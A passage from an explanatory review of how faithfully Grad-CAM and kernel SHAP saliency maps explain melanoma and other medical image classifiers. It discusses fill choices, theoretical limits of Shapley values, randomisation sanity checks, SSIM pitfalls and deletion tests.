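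*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reports a similar experiment with Shapley values. The values fell mainly on the background of the images when hidden cells were filled with zeros, but mainly on the objects when each cell had a fill colour chosen by training. The second map looks better but is not necessarily more faithful.

Other evidence suggests that the fill sometimes matters little. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) reports nearly identical test scores for its maps whether hidden areas were filled with zeros or blur. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) also reports similar results for zeros and average colour. But in one photograph of a skunk, replacing a single pixel changed the prediction to a mouse, probably because the black dot looked like an eye. Similar average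 scores can also hide differences between individual maps.

Black is a particularly bad choice in dermoscopy because many photographs have dark corners. Hiding a black corner with black changes nothing, so the corner gets a value of zero however much the network depends on it. In the three-region example, the photograph with "nothing" visible would still contain a dark corner and score 0.2. If nothing else changed, C would keep its 0.4 and B its 0.2, but D would drop from 0.2 to 0. The map would highlight only the lesion, even though a quarter of the score came from the corner. The reverse error can occur where the corner of a photograph shows ordinary skin. Hiding it in black creates a dark corner, and if dark corners raise the network's melanoma score, the skin gets a negative value.

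*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each superpixel with its own average colour hides less information from the classifier than using one colour for all of them, and that the problem gets worse as the superpixels get smaller. A small, evenly brown patch of lesion looks almost the same when filled this way, so the brown remains in the classifier's input. Filling with the average colour of normal skin removes the brown but may leave a smooth, skin-coloured hole with sharp edges in the middle of a lesion. Blurring keeps the overall colour but removes fine lines, which may make a pigment network look like a featureless blotch.

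A network can be trained to handle the fill, or the fill can be avoided. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches missing, and it became much less sensitive to hidden patches. A hospital would then have to use the retrained network as its classifier, because a map of one network does not explain another. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes a photograph as a collection of patches, can leave patches out. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) uses this to compute Shapley values without a fill, but most of the skin-lesion classifiers described so far are convolutional.

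The fill used to replace hidden regions can reverse the conclusion about a dark corner, so a kernel SHAP map is hard to interpret unless the paper states which fill was used. Young and colleagues don't specify the fill or the regions in their paper, although their code is public.

### What a region's value leaves out

A kernel SHAP map has some advantages over a Grad-CAM map. It shows evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Young and colleagues, for example, colour regions green if they count towards melanoma and red if they count against it. Its values are in the units of the score, so a reader can tell strong evidence from weak if the paper prints a scale. It can also explain the probability instead of the raw score, in which case a region that raises the scores for melanoma and naevus equally gets a value of zero.

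But a region's value, like a cell of a Grad-CAM map, does not show whether colour, texture or shape mattered, because hiding the region removes all three at once.

Asymmetry is even harder to show, because it depends on how the parts of the lesion compare. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to the melanoma score when both halves of a lesion are visible and don't match, and adds nothing when only one half is visible. Kernel SHAP gives each half 0.3, whichever half is misshapen. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the score stays at zero until every feature is present, all features get equal values, even when one is much larger than the others. A real network might behave more strangely, because hiding half of a round naevus creates a very asymmetrical shape.

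The value also has no simple interpretation in terms of the photograph. In the example, hiding the border from the full photograph lowers the score by 0.3, but B has a value of 0.2 because kernel SHAP averages this drop with the border's effect in images missing most of the lesion, which don't resemble any patient. A positive value doesn't mean that a more irregular border would raise the score further. Kumar and colleagues add that people usually want an explanation to compare two outcomes. A dermatologist wants to know why the network classified the lesion as melanoma rather than naevus, whereas kernel SHAP compares the photograph with a version completely covered by the fill.

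Lundberg and Lee's case for the method included two small studies of human judgement. In one, 30 people learned that a sickness score was 5 for either a fever or a cough alone but 2 for both together, and then divided the credit between the symptoms. Their answers were closer to Shapley values than to the results of a rival method. Young and colleagues cite this agreement as one reason for choosing kernel SHAP. The study shows that people who already understand a model find this way of dividing credit plausible, but it did not test whether hiding patches of a lesion reveals what a deep network computed.

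### What the theorems establish

Even Shapley values with no sampling error can be misleading. For example, a lesion might score 0.6 alone and a patch of hair 0.2 alone, while the photograph containing both scores 0.4. The hair adds 0.2 when it comes first and takes away 0.2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero, even though it lowered the photograph's score by a third.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features can have nonzero values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes-or-no variables. It counts a feature as relevant if the feature appears in at least one rule that explains the prediction with no superfluous parts. Defenders can reply that Shapley values were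 never meant to measure relevance in this sense. The proofs do not show how often the problem arises in trained networks, but they do show that a blank region on the map is not proof that the network ignored it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's attribution value can show if a network responds to small changes in that feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Its theorem applies to any method, including SHAP, whose values add up to the score (less a baseline) and which treats a sum of separate functions piece by piece. If the network could be any of a rich enough class of functions, then any value the method might report could come from a network that responds to the feature or from one that doesn't. Someone who knows only the value can do no better than guess whether the network responds.

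This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and checked whether the scores given to single pixels predicted how the network responded to changing them. SHAP was close to random guessing, but so were gradients and LIME, so the experiment may show mainly that single pixels are hard to explain. It also used a different approximation from kernel SHAP. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, such as superpixels, but it concerns changes too small to reach the fill. Anyone can test what happens when the fill replaces a ruler by making that replacement and reading the model's output.

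Later work has extended these limits and suggested ways around them. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which function the model could be computing. SHAP fails this test when the model could be any decision tree, but the paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues in reply to Bilodeau and colleagues that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features together can succeed. Superpixels are only a partial solution, because they group neighbouring pixels, while pigment on opposite sides of a lesion may carry the same evidence.

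Correlation also makes it risky to generalise from one network to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two correlated features have equal effects, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. It also shows that defining SHAP so that hidden features are filled in with realistic values does not solve the problem. A map that ranks a lesion's border as more important than its centre may be right about one classifier but wrong about another trained on the same photographs.

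Researchers who know these objections still use Shapley values for images. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues' criticisms but credits the approach with accounting for how a region's importance may depend on what else is visible. It also gives an example in which approximate Shapley values helped correct an object detector's failures. Correcting a detector is a more modest use than clinical justification, because the developers could check whether the correction worked.

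Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question first, then testing the network directly. They calculate that if the network's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 altered images would reveal a dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

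## What do sanity checks prove about a saliency map?

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Its picture of a pigmented lesion can look much like a saliency map, but it involves no classifier and so cannot explain one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that, on everyday photographs, some popular saliency methods produced pictures strikingly similar to an edge detector's. The paper therefore proposed two tests for a method to pass before anyone relies on its maps. Both tests destroy what a network has learned and check whether the map changes.

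### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces trained weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layers one after another, from the output layer back to the input, and compares the map with the trained network's map after each step. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest as trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, and repeated the test on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

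The label test compares a method's maps of new images from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels. The experimenter trains the second network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. In a medical example from Adebayo and colleagues, a map that stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

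Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks, and so did plain gradient maps, which record how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a similar gradient but discards negative values as it moves back through the layers, which produces a crisp, attractive picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate a child's age from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with all its weights randomized.

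A convolutional filter responds differently at an edge than in a uniform area, even if its weights are random. Edges can therefore show up in a saliency map even when the network has learned nothing about them.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test kernel SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested DeepLift SHAP, a related method that works backwards through the network's layers. Its maps changed when the weights were randomised, though the results depended on how the random weights were drawn. Kernel SHAP would almost certainly pass this test, because its values add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the full photograph and the fully hidden one, and random weights will almost always change that difference. But its superpixels could still trace the edge of a lesion after every weight had changed. Young and colleagues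 ran sanity checks for both Grad-CAM and kernel SHAP on melanoma classifiers.

### Why the verdict depends on the measure

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity to decide whether a map had changed. The first was the rank correlation between the two maps' pixel values. The second was the same correlation between absolute values, so that strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it. The third compared the directions of the edges in the two maps, and the fourth was SSIM, the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images.

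The measures sometimes disagreed. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while the photograph fades in from a blank image, still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost at once, while the other three measures still showed a resemblance to the original map. So integrated gradients passes if the comparison includes signs, but does badly otherwise.

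Grad-CAM has a similar problem, which matters more here. Adebayo and colleagues describe its maps as sensitive to the weights and list it among the methods that pass. But they note on their chart of SSIM scores for Inception v3 that Grad-CAM is "clustered together at the top" with guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps were among the least changed, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

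The formula for SSIM suggests why. For a small window at the same place in two maps, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{c+2\,m_1m_2}{c+m_1^2+m_2^2}\times\frac{d+2\,s_{12}}{d+s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two maps' mean values in the window, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are their variances, $s_{12}$ is their covariance, and $c$ and $d$ are small constants. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows. Where both maps are blank, every mean and variance is zero, so both fractions equal 1 and the window counts as a perfect match.

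Suppose the trained network's map evenly highlights one quarter of a photograph, the randomised network's map evenly highlights a non-overlapping quarter, and both are blank elsewhere. The half of the photograph that is blank in both maps scores 1 and the rest scores nearly 0, so the SSIM is about 0.5, although the maps' rank correlation is −0.33. Unrelated Grad-CAM maps can easily have a high SSIM because Grad-CAM's ReLU creates blank areas and its enlargement of the map smooths everything else.

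Adebayo and colleagues did test their measures on unrelated maps, but they used random pixel noise, for which SSIM is almost exactly zero. Grad-CAM cannot produce pixel noise from its coarse grid. A fairer baseline would be the SSIM between Grad-CAM maps of two unrelated photographs. Without that baseline, the high SSIM doesn't show that Grad-CAM ignores the weights, though the choice of measure can make Grad-CAM look better or worse in a test.

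### One object in the middle

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the weight test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a network has nothing but the digit to respond to. A map of a trained network should therefore highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may reasonably do so too. If the two maps match, the method may have been right both times. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that everyday photographs of a single, centred object have the same problem.

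They describe this as confounding. The task that researchers choose determines how the network is trained, and it also determines which images they use to compare maps. To separate the two, Yona and Greenfeld define the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ as

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The sum covers every task in which the image might appear, while the original test uses only one task.

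Their experiments add tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted half of the digit from about half of the images and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. This network's guided backpropagation maps for intact digits clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image. They trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it classified.

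They also joined small everyday photographs in pairs, one from each of two groups of classes. An espresso might appear on either side of a baboon, and the correct answer was always the picture from the espresso's group. After training, a ResNet-18 chose correctly about 77% of the time. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the map of a random network highlighted both pictures.

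Yona and Greenfeld found that a method that had failed the original test passed on tasks with a known answer. Their evidence is mostly example maps and covers only plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so it doesn't directly concern Grad-CAM. They agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they worry that a carefully run test might be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

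A dermoscopic photograph shows a single centred lesion, which makes it similar to their digit example. A trained melanoma classifier should respond to the lesion, and random filters will also respond most strongly to its edge and texture. If a map stays on the lesion after randomisation, the method may be ignoring the network, or the trained and randomised networks may both respond to the lesion. A better test would place two lesions side by side and train the network to diagnose only the one of a particular type, whichever side it is on. Planting an artificial mark that gives away the label serves a similar purpose.

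### What survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation did badly in the weight test but well in a different one. In 1,000 everyday photographs, they blurred the patches that each method ranked highest. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation changed the networks' scores more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also did better than plain gradients. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP and so had an interest in the result, but their explanation of the conflict between the two tests rests on mathematics that others can check.

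The SSIM score depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero for unrelated noise. Binder and colleagues prove that a program producing random noise would get close to the best possible result in the weight test, although its maps contain no information. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

The cascade causes another difficulty, because the earlier layers still work as trained while the experimenter randomises the layers near the output. If the earlier layers don't respond to uniform skin, randomising the later layers can't make the output depend on it. A faithful map must therefore leave that skin blank before and after randomisation, so the two maps will be partly alike.

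Strong activations also tend to remain important when weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues calculate how often random weights would make a group of weak activations contribute more to a unit than a group of strong ones. If the groups are the same size and every strong activation is at least ten times as large as every weak one, their formula gives a probability of about 3% at most. So if a classifier's last feature maps are most active over the lesion, a Grad-CAM map would often still highlight the lesion after the final layer was randomized. If it didn't, the most likely reason would be that the random weights had made the weighted sum of the feature maps negative over the lesion, which the ReLU sets to zero.

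Skip connections in a ResNet copy signals past some of the layers, so randomising one layer may do little to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones and the LRP maps barely changed. A faithful map should stay the same in that case, but the test gives a method a worse result for producing one. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

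*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two revised versions of the randomisation test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) tested them further. Neither version randomises the layers in sequence from the output backwards. The smooth version randomises the layers nearest the photograph first, so that learned features don't survive in the early layers. It also averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph, which removes much of the noise that improves gradient maps' scores. Gradient methods did worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. This noise therefore explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

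The efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes their entropy, $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the original map $e$ to the map $\hat e$ of a completely random network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

This version of the test assumes that a random network's output is more disordered than a trained one's, so a faithful map of the random network should have higher entropy. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across the networks and datasets. Entropy ignores where the scores are, so the test would not detect a bright spot that randomisation moved from the lesion to a corner of the photograph without altering its shape.

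### What a failure and a pass are worth

Given these objections, failing a sanity check does not always show that a method ignores the network, but it can still rule the method out as clinical justification. Suppose a method gives much the same maps of lesions for a trained classifier as for one with completely random weights, by a measure that can tell unrelated maps apart. The method may be at fault, or any network may produce a map that highlights a centred lesion. Either way, a clinician could have got much the same map from a network that had never seen a melanoma, so the map is not evidence of what the classifier learned. The method might still be useful on other images.

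Passing a sanity check shows only that a saliency map depends on the network. A method could highlight the darkest part of a photograph when the network calls the lesion a melanoma, and the lightest part when it doesn't. Random weights would change many of the diagnoses, and therefore many of the maps, so the method would pass. Yet its maps would not show which region the network had used. Among real methods, Grad-CAM passed both tests despite its averaging fault.

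Papers sometimes claim more than sanity checks prove. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new kind of image classifier and finds that its saliency maps change greatly when the weights are random. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result is consistent with that claim, but equally consistent with maps that depend on the weights and highlight the wrong regions.

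### Deleting the brightest areas

Removal tests come closer to testing faithfulness because they examine the trained network itself. In a deletion test, the experimenter covers patches of a photograph one at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. Experimenters usually summarize the result as the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a higher area is better. Tera and colleagues ran a single-step deletion test when they covered the brightest region of one melanoma map.

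As with kernel SHAP, something has to replace the deleted pixels, and the replacement may itself lower the network's confidence. One solution is the remove-and-retrain test, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes. Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and train new classifiers on what is left. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels were informative to the new classifiers, but the original classifier may not have used them. If a melanoma classifier relied on rulers and a false map highlighted the lesions, deleting the lesions would probably still lower any new classifier's accuracy, and the false map would pass the test.

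In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the results of deletion tests depend on what replaces the deleted patches. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans with seven saliency methods. They either replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or made the network leave the patches out of its computation. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for a random order of patches and for two of the methods.

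| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Patch left out | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When black covered the patches, Grad-CAM was hardly better than a random order and HiResCAM was no better. The black was far outside the range of the scans, so covering any patches ruined the prediction. When the network left the patches out instead, both methods clearly beat the random order.

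Poolpol and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, changed places at the top of the ranking, but their scores never differed by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals always overlapped.

Draelos and Carin's proof requires a single linear layer after the feature maps, but this network passes its features through a second transformer that combines the slices of the scan. Grad-CAM's clear lead over HiResCAM therefore doesn't contradict the proof, though it does show that HiResCAM isn't always more faithful when the proof's conditions aren't met.

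Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each scan's Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, so the result was no longer specific to one diagnosis. With patches left out, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come largely from separating one diagnosis from another, although the averaged version also treated negative gradients differently. These results come from one network with 57% accuracy, and other networks may behave differently.

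The convolutional classifiers common in dermoscopy can't leave patches out of their input, so a deletion test has to replace the deleted patches with other pixel values. The test also needs a harder baseline than deleting patches in random order. A disc in the middle of every photograph contains no information about the network, but it would probably beat a random order because deleting it removes most of the lesion.

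### Controls from a mammography study

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) used stricter baselines and tested whether saliency maps find cancer less often in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide it. The test used 1,345 mammogram views with cancers that radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of the others. The ratio of the map's brightness over the cancer to its brightness over the rest of the breast was 45% lower in dense breasts.

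Such a gap could come from the images, the classifiers or the saliency method. To find out, Jaheen replaced all the learned weights with random ones and repeated the comparison. The gap disappeared, so it depended on something the classifiers had learned. This test is more informative than checking whether random weights change a map, because it uses the random network as a baseline for a particular finding.

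Jaheen also built a map that involves no classifier. It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out. This map also did worse in dense breasts, but the gap was about half the size of Grad-CAM's. The difference between the two gaps was not significant after correction for the number of tests, so the visibility of the cancers might explain Grad-CAM's gap. Occlusion maps, which blur one area at a time and record the fall in the classifier's score, had a gap that did differ significantly from that of the classifier-free map. Dense breasts also contained more calcifications, which all the methods marked less well. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases removed 81% of Grad-CAM's gap in brightness.

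A similar control would be easy to add in dermoscopy. A map of how dark each pixel is needs no network, and it will highlight most pigmented lesions. If a paper reports that its Grad-CAM maps overlap the lesion outlines well, readers need to know whether the darkness map overlaps them at least as well.

Jaheen tested faithfulness by replacing up to 20% of the breast's pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. For every method, the classifier's score fell more in at least 94% of views when the pixels brightest on the saliency map were replaced first than when the dimmest were. Nearly all the maps therefore passed this test, even though about half of the Grad-CAM maps peaked away from the cancer. A map can contain some information about what the classifier used and still be a poor guide to whether it used the lesion.

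Jaheen measured directly how much the classifiers used the lesion by filling in the cancer and a narrow zone around it from the surrounding tissue and recording how far the score fell. Filling in any area might lower the score, so Jaheen subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. This measure, called lesion-specific reliance, requires the classifier and an outline of the lesion but no saliency map.

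Applying this test to dermoscopy would take some care. The median cancer in the mammograms covered 1.3% of the breast, which left plenty of room for comparison areas, but a skin lesion can fill so much of the photograph that no equal area of skin is left. Filling in the lesion would also produce a picture of bare skin, unlike any image used to train a classifier on lesions alone. Even if the score fell, that would not show which feature of the lesion had mattered.

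## What happened when both methods were tested on melanoma classifiers?

In a short 2019 paper, Young and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and kernel SHAP on melanoma classifiers in three ways. They ran each method twice on the same network, randomised the network's layers step by step, and compared the maps of three networks that were equally accurate.

### Thirty classifiers with the same blind spots

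Young and colleagues used photographs of 5,403 naevi and 614 melanomas from HAM10000. The full collection has more of both, so they presumably kept one image of each lesion. They held out 200 of each diagnosis for testing, which left only 414 melanomas for training, compared with 5,203 naevi. They trained 30 networks based on Inception, which had a mean AUC of 85%.

At least 25 of the 30 networks misclassified each of 17 test images. If each network got a quarter of the images wrong, independently of the others, the chance of 25 or more misclassifying a given image would be about 1 in 30 billion. The networks' errors must therefore be related. The networks may have learned the same misleading patterns from HAM10000, or the 17 lesions may look like the other diagnosis, in which case a dermatologist might get them wrong too.

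### Running each method twice

When Young and colleagues ran Grad-CAM twice on the same photograph and network, the two maps had an SSIM of 1. Grad-CAM has no random step, so this result was inevitable, and a program that always highlighted the middle of the photograph would also score 1.

Kernel SHAP samples randomly, so its maps differed between runs, with an average SSIM of 0.92. The average doesn't show which parts of the map are unstable, but a second study gives some indication. Sun, Chakraborti and Noble (2020), in *A comparative study of explainer modules applied to automated skin lesion classification*, applied Grad-CAM, kernel SHAP and LIME to a small convolutional network trained on all seven HAM10000 diagnoses. With 100 superpixels and 5,000 samples, kernel SHAP's maps of the same photograph changed from run to run in the skin around the lesion, where the values were small. Regions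 inside the lesion with high values stayed positive.

Sun and colleagues got steadier maps by using 50 superpixels, since hiding a larger piece of the photograph changes the output more, but the maps were coarser. Their result also means that a faint patch of colour beside a lesion in a single kernel SHAP map is poor evidence that the network used that area of skin. Running the method again takes little effort and would often show whether it did.

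### Randomising the layers

Young and colleagues then randomised the network in five steps and reported how far the SSIM fell at each.

| Step | Grad-CAM | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% |

The paper doesn't make clear what each figure compares. If each is a further loss of similarity to the trained network's map, the losses total 36% for Grad-CAM and 35% for kernel SHAP, and the final maps still had an SSIM of about 0.65 with the originals. If each figure instead compares a map with the one from the previous step, the table doesn't show how much the final maps differed from the originals.

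Kernel SHAP's later falls are also hard to tell from noise. Two runs on an unchanged network differ by 8% on average, and none of the last four falls exceeds 7%. If the figures compare neighbouring steps, variation between runs could account for all four. If they are measured from the original map, every comparison includes this noise and some of the later falls could be real, but a fall of 3% means little without a margin of error.

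Young and colleagues set no passing threshold for SSIM, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.65 means that a map changed a lot or a little. The score is especially hard to interpret because smooth maps with large blank areas tend to score high even when they are unrelated.

A year later, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) supplied the missing baseline in a study of chest X-rays, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They computed the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of maps from a trained network, with each pair showing two different images. A method passed if randomising the whole network made its maps less similar to the originals than this average, because a randomised network's map should resemble the original no more than a map of another patient does.

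Arun and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on an Inception v3, and it passed the randomisation test for both pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). For pneumonia, its SSIM after full randomisation was 0.369, well below the pass mark of 0.542. For pneumothorax, it was 0.430 against a pass mark of 0.435, a margin of 0.005 when the scores varied by about 0.1. Guided backpropagation also passed both times, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so the pass mark may be lenient. Arun and colleagues did not test kernel SHAP.

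These pass marks can't be applied to skin lesions. Most lesions in HAM10000 are centred, so the maps of two unrelated lesions probably look more alike than the maps of two chest X-rays. A final SSIM of 0.65 would be a pass if unrelated lesion maps averaged 0.7, but a failure if they averaged 0.6. Anyone with Young and colleagues' code and the trained networks could compute that average.

Young and colleagues also did not run a shuffled-label test, which is probably the more important omission for dermoscopy. If maps from a network trained on random diagnoses also highlighted the lesion, then highlighting the lesion would not be evidence of medical knowledge.

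### Equal accuracy, different maps

For the third check, Young and colleagues compared the maps that three networks with the same AUC produced for the same photographs. The maps differed by about 20%, which presumably means an average SSIM of about 0.8. Swapping one network for an equally good one therefore changed the maps about as much as the first step of layer randomisation, which changed them by 23% for Grad-CAM and 17% for kernel SHAP.

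Part of the difference between the kernel SHAP maps may be sampling noise. Grad-CAM has no sampling noise, so its maps differed because the networks differed, but the networks may still have relied on the same features. Arun and colleagues note that changing a single cell in the last layer's coarse grid can alter a large area of the enlarged map. Two networks could therefore use the same lesion border and still produce visibly different heatmaps.

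It is also possible that all three maps were faithful and the networks worked differently. Equally good models of the same data can solve a task in different ways, which Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) call the "Rashomon effect" in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared explanations across such models and found that the tuning of training settings and the choice of similarity measure both affected the results. Young and colleagues' networks probably differed in more than their random starting weights, because the name of the script that trained them refers to a data split and a search over training settings (hyperparameters).

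Two networks with equal AUC can misdiagnose different patients, and it is unsurprising if their maps differ where their diagnoses do. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) removes this complication by comparing only pairs of models that predict the same class for the same input. The maps still differed, often markedly when the models varied only in their initial weights. On image datasets, requiring the models to be closer in accuracy barely changed how well the maps agreed. The experiments used gradient maps, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, so they support Young and colleagues' finding but don't replicate it for Grad-CAM or kernel SHAP.

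Arun and colleagues did repeat the training when they tested Grad-CAM on X-rays. They trained two Inception v3 networks separately for pneumonia and two for pneumothorax. The AUCs were 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia and 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was above 0.5 for pneumonia and below 0.5 for pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues chose 0.5 as the pass mark because it is the midpoint of the scale, which is a weak reason. They also report that two Grad-CAM maps of different pneumonia images have an average SSIM of 0.542. A score just above 0.5 could therefore mean that two networks' maps of one patient are no more alike than one network's maps of two patients.

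They also compared the saliency methods with pairs of networks trained to outline the disease directly, which reached an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax. Some of that gap is probably an artefact of SSIM. A collapsed lung often takes up little of the X-ray, so the outlining networks leave most of the image blank, which raises their score.

The results of these comparisons depend a good deal on the measure used. In an earlier short paper from the same project, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), every method's maps differed considerably between two separately trained Inception v3 networks, but Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across different architectures when measured by rank correlation. Which network has the more stable explanations can also depend on the saliency method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model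 Method Pair* (2026) reports that Inception v3 did better than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM (overlaps of 0.777 and 0.699), but that the ranking reversed with a different saliency method.

I think the practical consequence is the same whether the networks or the methods are to blame.

A finding such as "the model concentrates on irregular borders" holds at most for the trained network that produced the maps. Haque and colleagues matched their melanoma maps to the ABCD rule using one network, and a second training run with the same accuracy might produce maps that fit the rule less well. A hospital that installs an updated classifier would need new maps, even if the AUC had barely changed.

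### What the maps highlighted

Young and colleagues also visually inspected the maps from a random selection of their networks. Some maps covered the whole lesion, as with the misclassified naevus described earlier. One network's maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

The researchers conclude that accurate models will "occasionally" assign importance to irrelevant features, and that models of similar accuracy produce different explanations. They don't treat the maps as a justification for clinical use, though a map that highlights areas far from the lesion might still be a reason to reject a prediction. They describe their sanity checks as basic and the work as first steps. The study covers only one collection of images, two diagnoses and one family of networks, and "occasionally" is too vague to apply as a rate to other classifiers.

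### Comparing the methods with each other

Sun and colleagues tried to judge faithfulness by agreement, reasoning that if three methods all describe the same network correctly, their maps should be similar. They chose nine photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, from the three diagnoses it handled best. LIME and kernel SHAP differed on three of the nine. Their agreement on the other six is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the two methods work in much the same way and could share errors.

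Grad-CAM highlighted the lesion in eight of the nine photographs and produced no map at all for the ninth. Sun and colleagues trace the failure to the softmax. If $p$ is the probability of a class and $y$ its raw score, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial y}=p(1-p)$$

At a probability of 0.99 this is about 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 1. Once the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and Grad-CAM can't use it to weight the channels. Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM on the raw score, which avoids the problem, so it seems to come from how Sun and colleagues applied the method. The problem still matters because it occurs when the network is most confident.

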